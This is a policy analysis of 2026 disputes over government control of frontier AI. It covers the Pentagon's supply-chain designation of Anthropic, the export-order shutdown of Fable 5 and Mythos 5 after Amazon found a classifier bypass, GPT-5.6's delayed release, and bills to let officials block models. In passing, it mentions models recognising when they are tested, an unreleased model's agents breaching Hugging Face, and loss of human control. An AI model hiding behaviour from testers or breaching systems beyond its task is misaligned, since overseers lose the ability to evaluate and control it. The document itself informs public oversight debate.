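Lin suspended the measures in the California case on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

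On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also held that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

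The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that such training "manipulates" the product, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He disagreed with Lin more directly on free speech. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for its opinions about AI.

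The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California result, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use when talking to a software vendor, nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told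 the Pentagon he had no objection.

Lin's account is more persuasive about models already in use, because the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could tamper with them. The majority's worry has more force for future models. Anthropic could train a later Claude to refuse the prohibited uses, and testing might miss this, since models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. But the same is true of every developer whose models the Pentagon might buy, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

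Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to that breadth in her dissent, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warned that agencies could use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

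On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the government-wide ban and the wider boycott are void.

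### Who held residual authority

The contract expressly prohibited both disputed uses. But it did not settle who would interpret the prohibitions in a doubtful case, who could grant exceptions, or what would happen if the Pentagon no longer accepted the prohibitions. The parties could therefore still dispute who held residual authority, even where the text looked clear.

In practice, the Pentagon ran the model and could see how it was used, so it could have broken the limits without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic controlled the training of the next version. Each side had to trust the other about what it could not see, and in court the Pentagon's stated reason for the designation was essentially that it had lost trust in Anthropic.

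The two sides were close by the time they negotiated the last clause, on the bulk collection of data. In a March 4 email, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael wanted to replace the words "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with." On a natural reading, the first phrase allows only what some law authorizes, while the second also allows whatever no law forbids. If Amodei was right that the law has not caught up with AI, the second phrase could allow a great deal of surveillance that the first would not.

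When a buyer and a supplier cannot agree, they usually part ways. The Pentagon could have done that, but instead it used its power over other companies to make refusal far more damaging to the supplier. This is the danger in dividing authority by contract with a government, which can use its sovereign powers against a supplier when negotiations fail. The courts took away some of that leverage but left the Pentagon able to exclude a supplier from its own work and its contractors' work. That may be enough to make other developers accept "all lawful uses" without contesting the term.

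The Pentagon could break with Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. It was harder for the government to do without Claude Mythos Preview, the model with exceptional hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model, according to news reports Lin cited.

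## The Fable 5 shutdown and the White House review of new models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), it then added, in consultation with American security agencies, about 40 software companies. By the end of the summer the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, delayed one of OpenAI's, and written a framework for reviewing new models that it would not publish.

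### The objection to wider Mythos access

In late April Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more companies and organizations access to Mythos. Lowenkron and Anderson reported on April 30, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, that White House officials had told the company they opposed the plan. The officials were concerned partly about security, because Mythos could enable dangerous attacks and a few unauthorized users had gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. They also reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without hampering the government's own use of the model. The government's interest as a customer therefore gave the White House a reason to limit access even where wider access was safe.

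Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the objection, because the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment. The White House's leverage was the threat of worsening its poor relationship with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

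Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Apparently nobody had settled whether approving the original list gave the government a say over later additions. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the additions damaged officials' trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next model.

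### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after months of argument between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its release to others. The final text cut this to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The same day, Anthropic announced it was expanding Mythos access from about 50 organizations to 200.

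The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could ask whether a model still under development was a "covered frontier model," a label based on the model's hacking ability. They could also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that would get a covered model after the government examined it. The order sets no criteria for choosing these partners.

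Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license to develop or release a model. This does not stop an agency from imposing a license under another law, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also prevents companies from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. Anthropic therefore could not rely on the order when the Commerce Department turned to export law ten days later.

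### The shutdown of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that company staff, private testers and the American and British governments had together spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

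Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards and told the company. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy did so that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

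Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sources close to Anthropic said the company had no notice before a 1 p.m. call, which gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Anthropic's executives argued that the bypass was minor, and the deadline passed.

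At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

### How an export order reached a hosted model

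Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers and sends customers only its answers, so customers abroad never receive the model itself. The Commerce Department still applied export controls to the service by combining a flexible procedure with a broad interpretation of "export". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that a transaction now requires a license, without first publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

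Export rules also cover some dealings inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The letter could cover foreign users in America only if using Fable 5 counted as a release of it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that the weakest part of the government's position. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable users do not see the model's weights or source code.

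The government could answer that a rival can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules do not treat giving a foreign national the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Distillation is less direct, so it is hard to see why it should count.

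Lutnick's other legal grounds also fit his letter poorly. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

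The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. An internet address can suggest that a user is in Chicago, but not whether that person is a citizen or permanent resident, who could still use the models, or a visiting student, who could not. Because the order took effect at once and carried penalties, Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. Officials had asked for a full shutdown at 1 p.m., but they had no statute for ordering one directly.

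### Two accounts of the bypass

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The workaround would have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners.

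Anthropic described a much smaller problem in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after its engineers spent two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. Fable 5 had identified some software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic distinguished this from a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. Nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

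Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making the same point as Anthropic about what other models could do.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how much danger the reported bypass posed. It named the models it compared, so others could repeat the comparison, whereas officials never published theirs. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, chose the tests, and gave Moussouris the report. Its comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers did with the bypass. On June 12 officials had to guess,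 without two weeks of test results, what a skilled attacker might do with it.

### The government's case

Officials argued that they had to act fast and had tried persuasion first. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours," as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had often clashed with Anthropic, said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). Officials told Fox Business that they had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. They felt that a company that talked so much about safety should have taken the warning more seriously.

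A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be true if Amodei was willing to repair the safeguards but not to withdraw the model in the meantime. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access."

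The need for speed is the strongest part of this argument. Taking a model offline does not undo the damage after it has helped someone break into a bank, so officials who wait for certainty may act too late. Anthropic's complaint that it received no details is also weakened by the fact that Amazon had already told it about the bypass. But urgency does not explain why the government's letter, which arrived more than four hours after the call, still did not set out its reasons, or why the government kept the controls on Fable 5 until June 30.

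### The critics' case

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but argued that it should do so under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the department had published no criteria for restricting a model already in use, no notice period and no way to appeal. It proposed requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before ordering a shutdown, with the order expiring after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Members of Congress raised similar doubts. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, called the order a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry.

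Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption and computer hardware long had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether a rule applied to them without learning how officials would test their products.

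Critics also suspected favoritism. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Sacks had accused the company of using fear of AI to get regulations that suited it. Sacks denied any connection between the Pentagon dispute and the export order. An official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other company's models had matched Mythos. Later in June, officials also restricted OpenAI's new model once they judged it comparable, which gives this explanation some support. However, they treated OpenAI more gently, making a request rather than issuing an order as they had with Anthropic.

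Favoritism is harder to rule out in the choice of customers. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with approved access and found no published criteria for joining them. A bank with access can find and fix flaws in its software months before a competitor without it. Small companies and university researchers have little chance of negotiating a place on the list.

The free speech objection is less developed. American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Legion Legaltech argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions. But Anthropic had never published Fable's weights, and the government could say it was regulating a hacking tool, whatever form the tool's output takes. Customers who use a model to write or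 do research have a stronger claim, because the order cut them off from many uses unrelated to hacking.

### The terms of restoration

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said the same when it released Fable 5.

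The government restored access in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations and to its foreign employees, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using a model, since they could check a short list of organizations but not the general public. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

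Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement made the product less useful to customers.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, promising to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, set aside computing power for government research, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. These terms came from private negotiations rather than a statute, so other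 developers could not tell which ones would apply to them.

As a result, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating bypasses, which may prove useful to the whole industry. It would measure how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. In June, one side called the bypass a national security threat and the other called it routine. With an agreed scale, they could have argued about its score instead.

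### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

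The limited release began on June 26 with 20 partners. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer," according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials made their choices. They told WIRED that they sent the government a list and received feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against attacks.

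CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light," and the company released the model to the public on July 9.

### Whether the review was voluntary

The White House rejected the phrase "green light." "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited Trump's June order as a bar on mandatory licensing, but the order's text states only that the order itself does not authorize any. In June, another administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

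There is some evidence that OpenAI cooperated willingly. No law prevented it from refusing, and it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. It also gave its own safety reason for releasing the model in phases, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might use the model.

The review was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the consequences of refusing. By the government's own account, Anthropic lost both of its best models within hours of declining to withdraw one. Less than two weeks later, the same administration sent OpenAI its request, about a model that officials considered comparable. Altman also discussed the release with Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic. A company with a model this capable could not safely decline the review, so OpenAI's agreement is poor evidence of what it would have done if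 left alone.

This resembles the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite, in which a severe penalty held in reserve keeps most dealings cooperative. In their model, however, the penalties are set out in laws that companies can read in advance. In 2026 developers had to infer the penalty from what had happened to Anthropic and could not know what would trigger it again.

### What each side could see

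Anthropic knew far more than officials did about how Fable 5 worked, but it did not know what result would lead them to act. The government, in turn, relied on companies for information. It learned about some of the organizations using Mythos only after Anthropic had added them. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and raised no objection, then learned of the bypass from Amazon. For a few days, therefore, real authority over Fable 5 depended heavily on Amazon, an investor in Anthropic with its own relationship with the White House.

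Release was the default on paper, but after June 12 the default in practice for the most capable models was to wait until officials were satisfied. De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the 30-day review period begins, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. Since OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before June 12, outsiders cannot tell whether its review stayed within the limit. De Mooy would make release the default after a fixed period and require the government to cite a specific legal power to restrict a model for longer.

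Developers could conclude from the summer that telling the government about a release and hearing no objection does not protect them, because officials can change their minds after launch. They could also conclude that it helps to send engineers to Washington before a dispute begins, as OpenAI did, and to submit customer lists without waiting for an order. One person told Axios that companies will not defy the White House.

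More worryingly for safety, the shutdown could discourage people from reporting flaws to the government. The Atlantic Council warned that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. Outside researchers could do the same. After Amazon reported a flaw in a model it also offered through its cloud service, the government took the model away from everyone, so the next company to find such a flaw might tell only the developer.

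### The unpublished framework and the task force

The agencies finished the framework that Trump's order required by the August 1 deadline. The White House arranged to discuss it with industry but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it.

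The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner discussed the questions this left open. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing could make testing worse, since British government testers had helped to examine Fable 5 before its release. De Mooy also cites a report that, a few days after Trump signed the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

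On October 15, a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

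By December the task force was also working on the accord that AI companies had signed with Trump in September. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reported that the accord has no legal force. On December 3 task force members met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House announced those deadlines, but it appears not to have published the framework for reviewing new models.

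## Laws that would let government block a model

In June 2026 the American government took two of Anthropic's models offline by stretching an export law. The European Union already has a statute that lets officials order a model off the market, and American legislators have drafted several similar bills. The statute and the bills differ mainly in whether officials act before or after a model's release, and in what happens if they do not act.

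### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that European legislators had scrambled to change the draft to cover generative models. They added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate others. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

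The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts led the drafting with input from about a thousand participants, and the companies that the Code regulates helped to write it through dedicated workshops with the drafters. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show this some other way. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

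That chapter requires each developer to write a safety framework and follow it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, drew on the chapter to write a sample framework for an imaginary company (METR, 2025). The company identifies the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and analyzes each one. It then decides for itself, at least at first, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

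The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

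Developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model in Europe, and the Commission has to build a case to reverse a release. This approach suits a model on a company's servers better than one whose weights are already public. The Act also largely exempts models still in research and development, although signatories of the Code promise to assess risks during development too. Four months is too short to show how firmly the Commission will use its powers against a large developer.

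### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Until 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei mostly supported laws that made developers publish their safety plans. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were no longer enough. He wanted a qualified third party to test frontier models and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, whose record with Boeing is mixed. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

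The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would let an agency act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

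The framework also lists optional limits on the agency. One would forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. If government scientists found that a model could help design a virus, but the company's evaluator had missed this, the agency could not use that finding to block the model. It would have to show that the evaluator was unfit or had not had enough time or access. This limit would protect developers from officials who invent a danger, but it would also stop the government from acting on its own findings when its testers are better than the company's.

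Another option would make the agency sue instead of issuing orders. In an emergency, it could get a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The June export order against Anthropic had no such limit.

On November 30, Amodei went further and called for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access," and the government could block models found unsafe. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced one.

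The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. A developer that finished such a model on January 1 could not use it to build the successor until March or April. As Common Dreams describes the proposal, employees and older models could presumably continue the research. The rule would be hard to enforce from outside because, unlike the sale of a product, an unreleased model's use in writing code for the next training run is visible only to people inside the company.

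OpenAI once asked for stronger controls than it does now. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. That month he and two colleagues also proposed an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect and audit the most advanced systems, check them against common safety standards and limit their deployment.

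OpenAI's more recent blueprint for a federal law has no such veto, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating a model. The main deterrent would be liability, since victims could sue the developer for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the blueprint states this as a single principle and does not specify the legal standard. Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. The institute also questioned the plan to build a new industry of private assessors, suggesting that a government team could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

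### The bills in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and give officials some power to block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December.

The oldest of these bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Government-licensed private organizations would assess developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had found the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors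 a reason to be thorough.

The July text is less demanding about how safe a model has to be. A developer has done enough if the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Read literally, this test could allow risks that many people would reject. A model worth $20 billion to society could pass despite a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $1 billion. The text also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic's framework warns that training a dangerous model may come to need less computing power.

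FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that, outside such emergencies, the July bill left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. It also objected that the bill would have overridden state laws immediately, while the bill's private assessors would take years to set up. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would preserve stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that this version still has no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

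Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as turning the Trump administration's informal practice into law. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before both internal and external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed too dangerous. The draft comes close to what ARI and dozens of other organizations had requested in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards written by the government and for more examination of models before companies use them internally.

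SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources that go into building them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That is a very broad power, and before using it, CAISI's scientists would have to agree on how to measure the growth of a model's abilities.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, is narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would review models for abilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that private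 testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves release decisions to developers and focuses on shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it might not have applied to that breach, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests.

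Other proposals would go well beyond reviewing models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years. Her plan is still an outline and does not define "AI company," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

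The table compares the main laws and proposals. A dash marks a point that the news reports on a proposal leave out.

| Law or proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Who can block or stop a model | Deadline and default | Penalties and appeal | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | Developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Commission | No approval needed; release is the default | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; appeal to EU courts | Mostly exempt |
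| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | No approval needed; release is the default | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue; fast court review | In risk reports only |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models | CAISI and private assessors | Nobody | Release if evaluators miss the deadline | Liability for severe harm | — |
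| FRONTIER | Over 10²⁶ operations | Licensed private organizations | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Developer decides; release is the default | Civil or criminal penalties | Developer's safety framework must cover it |
| MONITOR | Advanced models | Independent organizations | Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | — | — |
| SAFE AI | Advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Tests before deployment; most rules start after 18 months | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Tested beforehand |
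| American AI Security | Models chosen under Commerce Department rules | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30; then release | — | — |
| AI Kill Switch | Over $100 million in computing costs and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | No advance test | Department of Homeland Security | A system runs until officials order otherwise | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Not covered |

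### Day 60 with no answer

Suppose a developer submits a new model under the American AI Security Act. On day 1, it gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA is short of staff, so on day 30 it extends its review to day 60. If the developer has heard nothing when day 60 passes, it may release the model, even though no official has found it safe.

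If the NSA had sent a list of recommendations on day 59, the developer would generally have had to carry them out first. Officials running out of time therefore have a reason to send a hasty, sweeping list, because otherwise they lose their say. Developers, meanwhile, have a reason to answer questions slowly during the review period. A law could start that period only when the developer's file is complete, but then officials could delay the start by repeatedly asking for more information.

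If the law requires a license, as MONITOR would, the model stays off the market after day 60 until the agency approves it. The exception is a law that also treats silence as approval. The developer can complain to Congress or sue. American courts can order an agency that has delayed unreasonably to make a decision, but they wouldn't normally order it to approve the model. If the model would have earned $5 million a day, the developer loses $300 million in sales in the first 60 days and about $150 million in each further month. Customers also go without the model, including any who wanted it to fix flaws in their software.

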